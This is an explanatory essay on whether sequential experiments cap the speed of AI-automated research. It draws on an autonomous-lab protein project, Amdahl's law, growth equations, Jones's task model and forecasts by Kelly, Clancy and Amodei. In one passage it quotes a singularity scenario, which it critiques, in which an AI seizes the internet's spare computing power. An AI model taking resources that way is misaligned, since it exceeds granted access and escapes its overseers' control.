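# Whether research is held back by experiments that must run in sequence, and what that means for growth once research is automated

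## What it means for research to wait on experiments

Sequential experiments are trials that researchers cannot design or start until they know the results of earlier ones. Much of science and engineering works this way. For example, a chemist changes a recipe after seeing how the last batch turned out, and a drug company uses the results of a small trial to pick the dose for a large one. Economists who study growth have taken an interest in such experiments because research may be automated, meaning that AI systems would do all the tasks human researchers do now, including directing physical trials. This would make research labour far more plentiful, but it would not by itself make cells grow or patients respond any faster. Economists and forecasters disagree about what would follow. Some expect experiments to limit the pace of progress however much labour is available. Others still expect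 decades of progress within a few years, and others think the outcome depends on how quickly the means of working in parallel improve.

### A project in six rounds

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a project of this sort that already ran with little human labour. OpenAI connected its language model GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make a test protein by cell-free synthesis. This method mixes the protein-making machinery of broken-open bacteria with DNA, salts, amino acids and a source of energy. Nobody can predict from theory which mixture will work best, because the ingredients interact.

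GPT-5 designed the first round without any experimental data. The robots filled 146 plates, each holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, and the results were noisy: copies of the same mixture could differ by more than 40%. Staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. GPT-5 then designed a second round from the first round's data, and in its notes it suggested reagents that the laboratory did not stock. The team bought the ones on sale and made them available for the third and fourth rounds. After the third round the team also changed the DNA template and the preparation of the bacterial extract, and before the fourth it gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper that held the previous record. By the end of the sixth round, six months and 480 plates after the start, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram, against $698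 for the previous record. (OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) has a higher count, 580 plates, for the same six rounds.)

With enough robots, the team could have run 480 plates in the first week, but those plates would have tested only uninformed guesses. Serial depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of work in which each step must wait for the one before, and the project had a serial depth of at least six. Its cycle time, the calendar time from designing a trial to having a result that can guide the next one, averaged a month. Throughput is the number of trials that a laboratory can complete in a given period, and here it was about 80 plates a month. More robots would have raised the throughput without changing the serial depth.

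The mixtures were meant to incubate for 20 hours, so six incubations in sequence would take five days of a six-month project. The rest of the time went to other things, including buying reagents, repairing the procedure, retesting the best mixtures in larger vessels and sharing machines with other users. A project can therefore depend heavily on running experiments in sequence even when physical processes cause only a small part of the delay, and it would be a mistake to count all six months as unavoidable waiting.

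Other automated laboratories also work in rounds. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a 2026 review, describes an AI-run laboratory that improved a DNA-copying enzyme in three rounds. Sequencing with the improved enzyme had a 37% lower error rate than with a commercial one. The share of useful variants rose from about 60% in the first round to 70% in the third, which is consistent with each round drawing on the last.

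### Four limits that are easy to confuse

Discussions of research "bottlenecks" tend to conflate several limits that have different remedies. In OpenAI's protein project, for instance, robots let each round test thousands of mixtures instead of dozens, but the rounds still ran one after another. The robots mostly removed a shortage of labor, though OpenAI writes that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration" and that autonomous laboratories remove it.

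Serial depth measures the limit that arises when experiments depend on earlier results. Extra digital labour can ease this limit only indirectly. Better reasoning from old data may make a round of experiments unnecessary, or a wide first round may happen to cover the cases that a later one would have tried. But if the third trial needs a fact that only the second can supply, it must wait for the second, however many human or AI researchers there are.

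The time each trial takes is separate from the number of trials a project needs. A project that needs only one trial can still take years if the trial has to follow patients for that long. Thinking can't speed up an incubation or make a clinical endpoint arrive sooner, but it can shorten the design work before the trial and the analysis after it, which also count toward the cycle time.

Research is also limited by the number of trials that equipment and money allow. This limit on throughput would apply even if no trial depended on any other. OpenAI notes that once a laboratory runs thousands of reactions, the cost of reagents becomes the constraint. Digital labour alone cannot supply a centrifuge, but it can get more out of each run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that if experiments became the scarce input, it would be worth spending the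 equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on designing and analysing the most useful ones. People, and later robots, could also move into running more experiments.

Researchers are also limited by how well they can coordinate, a constraint that the economist Philip Trammell distinguishes from serial depth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they can make plans that do not duplicate one another, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Digital labour has an advantage over human labour here, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and exchange complete records without years of training. But the coordination problem is also larger, because there are many more workers.

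More digital labour therefore helps most with design, analysis and coordination, somewhat with throughput, and least with shortening physical trials. Its effect on serial depth, the number of experiments that must run one after another, is the hardest to judge, and much of the disagreement about automated research is about that effect.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing gives a first estimate of what faster thinking is worth when part of a project consists of waiting. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that the part of a program that engineers cannot speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If p is the share of the original time that can go faster, and s is how many times faster it goes, then

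speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten years. Researchers spend six of those years thinking, designing and analysing, and four waiting for experiments that can't be sped up. Here p is 0.6. If AI makes the thinking, designing and analysing ten times faster, those six years shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 years, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. If that work took no time, the project would still take four years, which is 2.5 times as fast as the original and only about seven months shorter than with the tenfold improvement.

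The table shows how long this project would take at several speeds of thinking, and how long it would take if someone also halved the waiting.

| Speed of thinking | With four years of waiting | With two years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 10 years | 8 years |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 times faster | 4.06 years | 2.06 years |
| Instant | 4 years | 2 years |

Halving the wait for experiments shortens the project by a fifth at today's speed of thinking, and by nearly half once thinking is a hundred times faster.

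In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to science as a whole. If AI could do 40% of the work 90 times faster, science would move only about 65% faster, and the gain could not exceed 67% however intelligent the AI became. He concedes that the analysis is simple and takes the bottlenecks as given.

The most important assumption is that the waiting time stays fixed while everything around it changes. It could instead become shorter or longer. Researchers who can do much more thinking might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, or find a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one, and then the four years would shrink too. But faster thinking also produces more proposals for the same machines, which can lengthen queues. In the protein project, incubations could overrun their intended 20 hours when the laboratory was busy.

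The formula also assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. Real teams analyse one trial while the next is running, so some of their thinking adds no calendar time, and speeding it up saves none. The formula also assumes that the work itself stays the same, whereas a team with much faster thinkers might choose a way to reach the same result with less waiting.

Even where the formula holds, people can disagree about what belongs in the slow part. Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), used the formula to argue against *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. He supposed that AI research consists of some 200 activities, and that AI gives no real help with ten of them, which make up 1% of the work. Research could then go at most 100 times faster. A commenter replied that the forecast concerned AI systems at least as good as the best human researchers at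 the whole job, and much faster. Such systems would speed up even the activities that can't be divided among many workers, by doing them at, say, thirty times human speed. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that he had misread the forecast on this point, though he still found its very high speed-ups hard to believe.

A long chain of reasoning is sequential, but a faster mind finishes it sooner, so it belongs to the part of research that can speed up. Once AI systems do everything that researchers do, the slow part consists of waiting for things to happen in the world or for computers to finish a calculation.

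### The standard equation for technological progress

Amdahl's law gives the finishing date of one project. A country with ten times the laboratories could start ten such projects together and finish them all after 4.6 years, with ten times the discoveries and none of them any sooner. Growth economists care about the total, and they usually describe it with an equation that has no projects in it:

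growth rate of A = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. S is research input, the amount of effective research work done at a given time by people or machines. The constant c sets the scale.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much faster progress becomes when more research input is applied at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.75, the value MacAskill uses, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it about 32 times as fast. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work.

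The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder as technology advances. This effect is usually called "fishing out", because people catch the easy ideas first. If β is 2.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain to about a fifth of what it was.

Between them the two exponents fix the long-run growth rate. Suppose research input grows steadily at the rate g_S, and write g_A for the growth rate of technology. For g_A to stay constant, the product S^λ · A^(−β) must stay constant too, so the gain from extra research has to cancel the loss from rising difficulty exactly. The first factor grows at the rate λ·g_S and the second shrinks at the rate β·g_A. Hence λ·g_S = β·g_A, or

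g_A = λ·g_S / β

With the values above and research input growing at 4% a year, technology grows at 1.25% a year, whatever the level of S. A one-time tenfold jump in research input makes progress 5.6 times as fast at first, but the effect fades as A rises and ideas become harder to find. Technology keeps growing faster only if research input does too, which is why forecasters pay close attention to how quickly the AI workforce could multiply after it takes over research.

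The equation does not account for waiting. For every λ above zero, any speed is possible with enough research input, since making progress k times as fast requires multiplying S by k^(1/λ). At λ = 0.75, making a year's worth of progress in a single day takes about 2,600 times today's research input, and under the equation a still larger workforce could do it in a minute. A low λ raises the input needed for a given speedup but does not set a minimum time. Trammell, who objects to the equation on this ground, gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity will not double in the next ten minutes however many of today's engineers join the team, because they must find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

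The choice of curve matters a lot when research input is far from today's level. In a footnote that credits Trammell with the point, MacAskill tries a version in which growth rises with the logarithm of S, leaving out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. He sets it so that a small increase in research input has the same effect today as it would with λ = 0.75. A ten-million-fold increase then raises productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times. The standard curve, also with difficulty held constant, would make progress nearly 180,000 times as fast. The two curves give similar results for modest changes in the number of researchers, so observing such changes would hardly help distinguish them. Growth has no ceiling even on the logarithmic curve, but each further rise of the same size requires a much larger increase in research input than the last.

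### How far thinking can replace experiments

The equation combines all research into S, so it cannot show what happens when thinking becomes abundant and experiments do not. Economists therefore build S from several inputs and add a substitution parameter, ρ, for how well one input can replace another. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes this parameter as θ and explains it as a choice of which kind of average to take of the inputs. At ρ = 1, S is their ordinary average, and plenty of one input makes up for a lack of another. As ρ falls below zero, the average moves closer to the smallest input, until at minus infinity the scarcest input alone determines the result.

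If thinking and experiments count equally and both start at 1, research input is 1 for any value of ρ. If thinking then rises to 100 while experiments stay at 1, research input rises to 50.5 with ρ = 1 and to 10 with ρ = 0, the geometric average. With ρ = −1, the harmonic average, it rises to 1.98, and more thinking can't raise it past 2. With ρ at minus infinity, it stays at 1.

Jones notes that Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1, where overall speed is a harmonic average of the speeds of the parts, weighted by the share of time each one takes. In his example with that value, machines take a third of research spending and people take the rest. If the machines become infinitely productive at their tasks while people's productivity stays the same, progress goes 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's formula with p at one third would give only 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 arises because a laboratory that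 no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines can hire 50% more people for the tasks that hold it back.

That second gain depends on being able to buy more of the scarce input. Laboratories can hire more technicians and buy more plates and microscopes, so a low ρ need not hold research back for ever if investment in laboratories keeps up with the supply of thinking. Doubling the thinking and the experiments together doubles S at any value of ρ, and under the standard equation a large enough S again allows any speed. More money can pay for a second laboratory and twice as many plates in each round, but the results of the fifth round still have to wait until the fourth has finished.

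## The view that experiments set the pace of progress

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *Thinkism* (2008) that waiting for experiments would keep even a superhuman AI from changing the world overnight. He was answering Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and other writers who expected a "singularity", in which AI designs ever better AI and soon solves every technical problem. In one version that Kelly quotes, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more hours, and orders some from laboratories by e-mail. Two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly thought "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

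"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main objection is that solving problems also takes data, and that "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." He argues that no AI, however clever, could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, or get fusion working in a day by going over the records of past nuclear experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

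Collecting the data also takes time. Most experiments on living things take "years, or months, or at least days", because nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell. Kelly expects researchers to build simulated cells that run far faster than real ones, but they will still have to check the simulations against real cells. A team that has simulated a drug's effects on the body over ten years needs ten years of observations to confirm the result, unless older records already contain them.

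Kelly has "no doubt" that AI can accelerate research, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would. But he denies that discoveries would follow within hours or days of its arrival, which is compatible with a very large acceleration. Thirty experiments run in sequence would take about seven months if each lasted a week, and thirty years if each lasted a year. Kelly thinks that a cure for ageing would take "many generations of experiments on living organisms", but he does not estimate how many, for that problem or any other.

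*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, discusses how much data a conclusion requires and whether experiments could run faster than people are used to. On the amount of data, it lists inventions that came long after their ingredients were available. People were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. The Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. In such cases, people lacked the idea. A more intelligent researcher might therefore learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would learn from a thousand.

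These examples show that people can overlook what they already have the means to find. For cell ageing or fusion, though, the necessary facts may be missing. The essay also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, as a sign that the right kind of mind can manage with very little information. But those participants had presumably seen Napoleon's portrait before, and they relied mostly on that earlier information. Needing fewer experiments also does not always shorten the wait, since a thousand trials run at the same time can finish sooner than ten that must run one after another.

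*Think Twice* proposes running experiments faster, making them smaller, running many at once and choosing them better. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. These would greatly increase the number of experiments completed in a given time, but would not reduce the number that must run in sequence. In physics, a smaller experiment can also be quicker. A grain of diamond falling through a microscopic vacuum chamber lands much sooner than a weight dropped from a tower. The essay also suggests that chemists could build networks of reactions that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. It gives no working example, and researchers would have to check such a network against real cells, just as they would a simulation.

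As historical evidence, the essay cites the Second World War, when, by its author's rough guess, innovation ran three or four times as fast as before, although natural processes ran no faster. It attributes the speedup to more money, more scientists, harder work and better contact among scientists. Radar and the jet engine were well under way before 1939, so the guess is generous, but the war suggests that peacetime research contains a lot of avoidable delay. The two essays disagree less on the main point than their tone suggests. *Think Twice* accepts that researchers would need physical experiments to verify their models, and it expects an AI to absorb each verified piece of knowledge and reuse it at computer speed.

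### What holds up a biomedical project

*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), by the biologist Ran Blekhman, is about AI systems that researchers already have, whereas Kelly wrote about a hypothetical superintelligence. Blekhman had just read two papers in *Nature* on such systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, which review literature, propose hypotheses and interpret data in hours. He grants that this work used to take a research team weeks or months, but argues that it was never what held up most projects.

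He lists many real delays. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals go through years of revision first. Recruiting patients for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases the first useful result comes only when the animals have grown old. Ethics boards must approve work on people and animals, universities negotiate contracts over samples and data, and shared instruments have waiting lists. Training a scientist takes years, and revising a paper for a journal can too. Researchers also have to repeat experiments that fail.

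Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to this picture. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by just under 5%. The 5% is an assumption, and it covers only part of what present tools do. Automated research would also include designing the trials, running the laboratory and writing up the results, so a much larger part of the project would speed up. Some other delays would shrink too, because operators could copy an automated researcher instead of spending years training a new one, and journals could easily find reviewers. But the mice would still age at the same rate, and ethics review would take as long as it does now unless institutions changed their rules.

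Only some of the delays Blekhman describes come from waiting for experiments, and he does not estimate what share. Most of his remedies are institutional. He proposes that funders decide on grants within weeks, and that universities speed up ethics review and invest in shared equipment and technical staff.

One of Blekhman's examples is Capable, a start-up in San Francisco. It announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The drug-designing AI is one of the laboratory's six parts, which also include rapid drug synthesis and testing in cells and mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory and owed little to AI. But the example also counts against the idea that biology sets the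 pace. The cells and mice were no quicker than anyone else's, so the company must have saved time on synthesis, handling, queues and permissions. A result within a day can guide the next design, but it cannot reveal an effect that takes months to appear.

Blekhman also draws on productivity statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. The gains came in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work, and Blekhman expects science to follow a similar course, which explains the "yet" in his title. He cites a study of executives in which about 90% of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity over three years. The evidence from research papers is similar. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that output per author had risen since late 2022, mostly because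 teams of co-authors had grown, and that papers did not seem to contain more tables, figures or theorems. Brand took up the question after seeing no explosion of new papers in economics. Few economists have to wait for laboratory experiments, so the slow start in their field must have other causes, perhaps the time people take to change how they work. The same causes may explain part of the lag in biology.

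### Clancy's many small bottlenecks

The economist Matt Clancy sees experiments as one of many obstacles to explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), he and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most or all human work would bring such growth, which they defined as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for a decade or more. For output per person, that means about 20% a year. Besiroglu put the probability at 65%, and Clancy at 10 to 20%.

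Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the rate at which AI takes over tasks, and some of them concern time. Crops need a season to grow. Researchers form a theory, plan a test and then run it, which involves "waiting for natural processes to play out": a disease has to progress, a social programme has to take effect, or engineers have to build and launch a rocket that may explode. A robot might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the data it needs and doing the job produces data no faster for a robot than for a person. This applies Kelly's argument about missing data to ordinary work.

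Besiroglu agreed that many tasks depend on slow feedback, but he doubted that the delays would stay as long if a thousand times more thinking went into research. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at nearly the same time, instead of one a year. They would waste many rockets, but an economy held up by such tests would be willing to pay for them. He also expected better-designed experiments, and simulations that make some trials unnecessary. Clancy replied that much of this was speculative, since nobody knows how much an AI could learn from parallel trials or simulations. He added that time is an obstacle in some industries, and data, materials or regulation in others. He thought no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but that together they would.

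This kind of argument is hard to test because ruling out one obstacle leaves the others. Its main support is that growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year even though machines have taken over one task after another for more than a century and spending on research has risen. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas AI that can do everything a person can might replace many tasks at once. That has never happened before, so the steady 2% is evidence only about partial automation.

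Clancy described a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain why partial automation does so little. In the model, inventors must complete every one of a large number of tasks to produce a new technology. If machines take over half the tasks, however fast they are, invention does not speed up at first, because the other half take as long as before. Once the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each task has twice as many people and takes half the time. This works only if people can share the remaining tasks. Extra staff make no difference when the slow task is waiting for a tumour to grow in a mouse.

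### Jones's model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones has since worked out a model in which a shortage at one task slows research down without fixing its speed completely. Research consists of a great many tasks, from reading papers to running a centrifuge, and either people or machines perform each of them. How much gets done at a task depends on how much labour or equipment the laboratory puts into it and on how productive that labour or equipment is. The substitution parameter ρ determines how the tasks combine:

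rate of progress = c · (average of r^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Here r is the amount done at a single task, and c covers everything else, including how hard further progress has become. Because ρ is negative, the tasks where the least gets done have the most weight.

The laboratory divides a fixed budget to make the fastest progress. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more per dollar than a person would. How much AI can add then depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, their productivity at those tasks, and ρ.

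At ρ = −1 the solution is simple. The best plan is to spend on each task in proportion to the square root of what a unit of it costs, so a task that costs four times as much per unit gets twice the money and half the output. Suppose AI becomes so productive at some tasks that they cost practically nothing. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, and

gain in speed = 1/u²

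where u is the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI has not improved. One factor of 1/u is the gain that Amdahl's formula would give, and the other comes from moving the money.

Jones starts from American and OECD statistics in which labour takes about two thirds of research spending. He treats the remaining third as spending on machines, although it includes buildings and materials. His main cases are these:

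| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Share of budget on other tasks (u) | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All present machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All present machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

In the case with the smallest gain, AI replaces computers and similar machines, while telescopes, chemicals and buildings stay as they are. The other cases differ mainly in how many human tasks AI takes over. Jones therefore argues that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make research ten times as fast, AI must take over about half of the human tasks, however well it does them. If it takes over 60%, machines must on average become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if it takes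 over 80%, about ten times is enough.

Automating every task is not enough by itself either. In another of Jones's cases, machines perform half of all research tasks at the start and account for a third of the spending, which implies they are about four times as cost-effective as people. If they then take over the remaining tasks with the same advantage, research again goes only 2.25 times as fast.

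Jones's formula also covers a case he does not work out, in which AI takes over all human research tasks but laboratories still need physical equipment that AI cannot replace. If that equipment accounts for half of present machine spending, it makes up a sixth of the original budget, and research goes 36 times as fast.

Fields differ in how much of their work AI could take over. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the tasks are cognitive, so Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously. If 5% of the budget went to tasks AI could not improve, progress could become at most 400 times faster, even with unlimited intelligence for everything else. In drug development and particle physics, experiments are a large share of the tasks, and he thinks progress might accelerate only modestly. If experiments that AI could not improve took half the budget,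 progress could become at most four times faster.

All these figures describe the initial jump in speed, part of which would fade as ideas become harder to find. But Jones warns against dismissing small gains. Raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about the 1.44-fold increase in the table, would make people about fifty times richer after 150 years if the higher rate lasted, compared with about fifteen times richer at 1.8%.

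### Waits that money does not shorten

Jones's model measures progress per dollar, so it can miss a wait that is long but cheap. Suppose a study of ageing costs $10 million and takes five years. Keeping mice until they grow old takes three of those years but costs only $500,000. If AI does everything else for nothing, u is 5%. The laboratory can then afford twenty times as many mice, and unlimited analysis makes the results from each mouse count for twenty times as much, so the formula gives up to 400 times as much progress per dollar. The mice still need three years to grow old, so the first results arrive after three years instead of five. A field with that much more evidence might well need fewer rounds of experiments, but the model does not include rounds.

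If a laboratory cannot buy more of a scarce task, it gains nothing by moving money, and each figure falls to its square root, from 225 times to 15 and from 36 times to 6. Even these figures are too high as estimates of how much sooner the next result will arrive if the wait takes up a larger share of the time than of the budget.

Jones takes prices as given because research makes up only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but if AI led every laboratory to spend its savings on microscopes and animal facilities at the same time, these would become more expensive until suppliers caught up.

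In another respect, Jones's model is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that equipment AI does not replace keeps its initial productivity, but AI researchers could design better instruments or learn more from existing ones. In the case where only a sixth of the original budget remains, making the remaining equipment four times as productive raises the gain from 36 times to 144. Researchers would have a strong reason to work on this, since thinking would be abundant and little besides equipment would be scarce. Equipment has improved greatly before. Jones describes telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers as "virtually infinite improvements over human senses of observation".

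But new instruments can also create work. Jones reports a comment by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who examined how computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important ones. A more sensitive detector, for instance, records events that someone must then interpret and follow up with further experiments. The model cannot show this added work because its list of tasks is fixed.

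These errors do not generally cancel out. The model probably understates the limit where a natural process is slow but cheap, such as ageing in animals, and overstates it where the obstacle is a clumsy or expensive instrument that better engineering could improve.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The figures above also depend on setting ρ at −1. Jones's most direct evidence for that value comes from work he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated ρ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that it appears to be below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. But they inferred it from differences between the people who did the research. How far a strong researcher can make up for a weaker colleague may be a poor guide to how far an AI can make up for a missing microscope.

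Jones adds two informal tests. If failure at one critical task ruins a whole project, ρ cannot be above zero. And if progress does not take off when some important task becomes vastly easier, ρ is probably well below zero. He takes an example from his own field, economics. It would take him a lifetime to invert the matrix for one large regression by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, yet understanding of the economy has not improved on anything like that scale. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, has likewise not done much by itself to speed up drug design as a whole. (Folding was also the first scientific problem that the AI solved in the singularity story Kelly quoted.)

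Such examples count against a ρ near 1 but are less useful for distinguishing moderate bottlenecks from severe ones. Suppose a task takes 5% of a field's budget and a new tool makes it free. The field speeds up by 11% if ρ = −1 and by 29% if ρ = −0.25. Either change would be hard to detect in the history of a science, let alone the difference between them.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, come closer to the question because they compare research labour with research capital, which includes equipment. Using American data from 1968 to 2019 and measuring output by patent applications, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. This is roughly the percentage by which laboratories change the ratio of capital to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so their estimate puts ρ between about −0.43 and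 −0.25. Research still needs both people and equipment, but the bottlenecks are milder than Jones assumes.

For values of ρ other than −1, the gain in Jones's model is (1/u) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ. With the estimates from Growiec and colleagues, his four cases come out as follows:

| Share of budget on tasks AI has not improved | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.43 | ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 1.44 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
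| 2/3 | 2.25 times | 3.9 times | 7.6 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1/15 | 225 times | 8,300 times | 760,000 times |

The choice of ρ changes the answer by less than a factor of two when AI improves only a small part of research. When AI takes over nearly everything, the answers range from 225 to 760,000 times, and none of them is a sensible forecast. The estimates of ρ come from decades in which laboratories had somewhat more or less equipment for each researcher, so they are not evidence of what happens when thinking is practically free and equipment is not. Clancy objects to growth models in general for the same reason, doubting that they can give reliable numbers so far outside historical experience.

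Findings by Growiec and colleagues also partly support Kelly. They find that the capital needed to discover new ideas has become scarce, and they prefer this to the usual explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. On their account, American research has been short of equipment more than of thought. But their estimate cannot distinguish a shortage of equipment, which laboratories can buy, from waits that more equipment would not shorten, because patent counts do not record how long experiments took.

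## The view that automated research would compress decades into years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepted that experiments take time and often depend on earlier ones, but still expected automated research to speed up progress enormously. He predicted that sufficiently powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Moorhouse used the growth economists' equation to reach a similar figure for technology as a whole.

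### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It runs in millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. He stresses that it would do everything biologists do, including inventing new methods, not just analyse data. Blekhman's example, in which AI speeds up 5% of a project, is therefore not an objection to this forecast.

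Amodei doubts that such a system would transform the world within days, but he also doubts that slow institutions and missing data would leave it nearly useless. He suggests asking of intelligence what economists ask of labour and capital, namely how much a little more of it would help. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and more intelligence likewise helps little where something else is scarce. (Jones put numbers on these "marginal returns to intelligence" with his model of research tasks.)

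Cells, animals, machines and people respond only so fast. Amodei counts sequential experiments among the delays that the outside world imposes. Because of such delays, he writes, a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. Data may also be missing, and like Kelly, he cites particle physics as an example. Some systems are so chaotic that even vastly more computing power extends predictions only slightly. Human laws, ethics, habits and the laws of physics also limit what people can do.

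So far this is close to Kelly's view. But Amodei thinks most of these limits are tightest at the start and that intelligence gradually "routes around" them. AI might develop ways to learn from cells what now takes live animals, build instruments to collect the missing data, or help to reform the clinical trial system. These workarounds also take time, because researchers have to check a cell-based method against animals before relying on it, and a larger particle accelerator takes years to build. A workaround is worthwhile if one round of checking saves many later trials, so it can speed up research much more over ten years than over one.

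Amodei bases the tenfold figure on a guess about where progress in biology comes from. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, for some 25 years before anyone realized it could be used to edit genes. Successful projects often had little money. He also thinks most discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many of them at once.

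This evidence is about discoveries, and only indirectly about treatments. If major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the follow-up work that makes up the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast. Reaching ten times requires the follow-up work, which includes most of the long trials, to speed up as much as the discoveries. Like the late inventions in *Think Twice*, the list of overdue discoveries leaves out cases where people had the idea and spent years waiting for results.

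Amodei says experiments are why he does not predict a hundredfold speedup. To get a hundred years of progress in one year, researchers would need a great many things to work the first time, including animal experiments and expensive new equipment. Each attempt takes time, and he thinks researchers must make some "irreducible" number of attempts to learn what they cannot deduce.

Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as large a speedup as the hundred years in one that he rejects. He objects to the short deadline. He pictures a fixed delay of some years, during which a very large number of projects can run side by side. That picture is right only if serial depth hardly grows with the amount of progress. If each century's discoveries build on those of the century before, then 1,000 years of progress contains a much longer chain of steps than 100 years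 does, and it may not fit into the same decade. Although today's possible discoveries are independent of one another, many later ones will need tools that nobody has invented yet.

The forecast's timeline also limits how many successive tries a treatment can take. Amodei expects a drug that works really well to need about a year, and thinks that "a few tries" will usually be enough. At that pace, five to ten years would allow five to ten tries in sequence. A disease that needs twenty would still be uncured at the end of that period, even if hundreds of other projects had succeeded.

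Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but he does not think this would change the estimate much, because by then intelligence would no longer be the scarce input. Readers who expect more from superintelligence can object that he never estimates the minimum number of sequential rounds of experiments, so his limit of about tenfold is as much a guess as the speedup itself.

### A century of technology in ten years

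MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen if all the technology that people would otherwise have in 2125 arrived within ten years. They think this much progress, or far more, is more likely than not once AI can replace human researchers. Their estimate comes from the standard equation, in which the growth rate of technology equals c · S^λ · A^(−β).

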